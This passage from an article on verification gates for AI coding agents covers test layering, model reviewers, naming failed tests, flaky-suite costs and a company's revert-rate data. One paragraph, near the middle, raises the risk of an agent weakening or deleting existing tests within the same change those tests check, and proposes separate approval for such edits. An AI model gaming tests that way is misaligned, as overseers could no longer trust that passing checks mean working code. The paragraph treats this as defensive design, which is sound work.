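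The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Cutting a later version of the instructions from 107 lines to 20 coincided with a rise in solved tasks from 12% to 50%, on a very small set of tasks. In an earlier comparison, the agent solved as many tasks with a prompt more than twice as long as it did with the short one. Newer models have much larger context windows, so prompt length should matter less to them.

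A third reason applies to any model. A test written for a new fix checks the new behaviour, so it can miss regressions in old behaviour that the agent may not have thought about. Telling the agent to write that test first doesn't draw its attention to the invoices.

An agent may try to run the existing tests and fail because it uses the wrong command. In an example from *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), an agent working on Django failed eight times to start a test because it used the usual test command for Django projects, but Django's own suite runs from a separate script. Once the agent found the script, all 31 tests passed. Including the correct command in its instructions would have helped more than a long explanation of why testing matters.

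### The layers of a gate

A gate can use selected tests for speed and the full suite for coverage. Suppose the full suite takes 40 minutes, the selected tests take one minute, and an agent makes 30 edits. Running the full suite after each edit takes 20 hours. Running the selected tests after each edit and the full suite once at the end takes 70 minutes.

The full test run before merging is still necessary because source code analysis misses connections that arise only while the program runs. That run should test the change together with everything merged in the meantime. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name, each change passes alone but the combination fails. Jarmak therefore ties every verdict to the exact version of the code, the verifier and the environment. Jarmak also distinguishes a gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without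 stopping the change.

A review by another model should probably stay advisory. When Cuadron and Gupta had their ten models judge finished work, the lenient ones accepted 77 to 95% of wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58% of correct ones.

The gate should also name the tests that failed. Telling agents only that "verification failed" and allowing one repair raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. It also raised the share of chains with a regression by three to nine points, presumably because the agents were editing without knowing what was wrong. For the two models that Cuadron and Gupta studied more closely, one round of feedback that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds that didn't.

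Occasional false alarms did little harm in the same experiments. When the researchers randomly rejected one in ten correct submissions, close to the 9.5% in the earlier example, the completion rate fell by at most two percentage points. Rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit. However, these agents moved on after one repair, and a gate that blocks until everything passes could keep an agent working on a fault that doesn't exist.

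Every bug fix should add a test so that the same fault can't return unnoticed. The harness in *ExecCritic* (2026) accepts a new regression test only if it fails on the unrepaired code and passes after the repair, like SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests. As these tests accumulate, their reliability matters more. At the same rate of chance failures, a suite of 5,000 tests would block 39% of sound changes.

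Finally, an agent shouldn't be able to weaken existing tests in the same change that those tests are meant to check. Some old tests do have to change, though, so a complete ban on edits would go too far. For instance, Lua 5.3 added a separate integer type, which altered the results of some calculations, so a correct upgrade fails tests written for 5.2. One solution is to let agents add tests freely but require separate approval for edits and deletions, with the changed requirement given as the reason.

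Agents may also leave tests alone when they should update them. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that pull requests made with agents were less likely to modify or delete existing tests than those made without them. In a case from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a 12-line change to a Java library required updates to five tests. The agents repaired the three that failed but overlooked an outdated one that still passed. A gate can't detect an outdated test from its result, but it can easily check that an edited test still contains an assertion, as *Testing with Coding Agents* recommends.

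A gate protects only what its tests measure, as the 19 regressions that got past Bun's large suite showed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent with more than 300 tests, that passed every check even though the agent had become less effective or more expensive to run. No test ran the agent on a sample of programming tasks and compared its results with those of the previous release.

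### Doubled output and flat revert rates

Evidence from one company looks more reassuring than the benchmarks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double output with AI. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

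Developers undo a harmful change with another pull request, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly, even though the share that a human reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but say they can't rule out slower or less visible harm.

Total breakage can rise even if the share of pull requests that are reverts stays flat. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold and all pull requests per developer 1.8-fold. If 20 of every 1,000 pull requests had been reverts before, 28 of every 1,800 would be now. The share would fall from 2% to 1.6%, but users would encounter 40% more changes bad enough to revert.

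Developers also repair many faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one, especially once other work depends on it. Bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6-fold, faster than any other type. Some of the rise may be because AI tools write clearer titles, which make fixes easier to recognise. The data didn't include the company's issue tracker, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its developer was no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature, but this check misses fixes by colleagues and faults that take longer to appear.

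The revert rate also counts only reverts, so it doesn't show which changes were undone and it misses faults that nobody has noticed. The study doesn't describe the company's tests, so it can't show whether a good gate, careful developers or luck kept the rate flat.

Regression tests could give a better count. When developers fix a bug and write a test for it, they can run that test on older versions to find the change that introduced the bug. Over a year, this would show how many changes of each kind had broken something, including those that nobody reverted.
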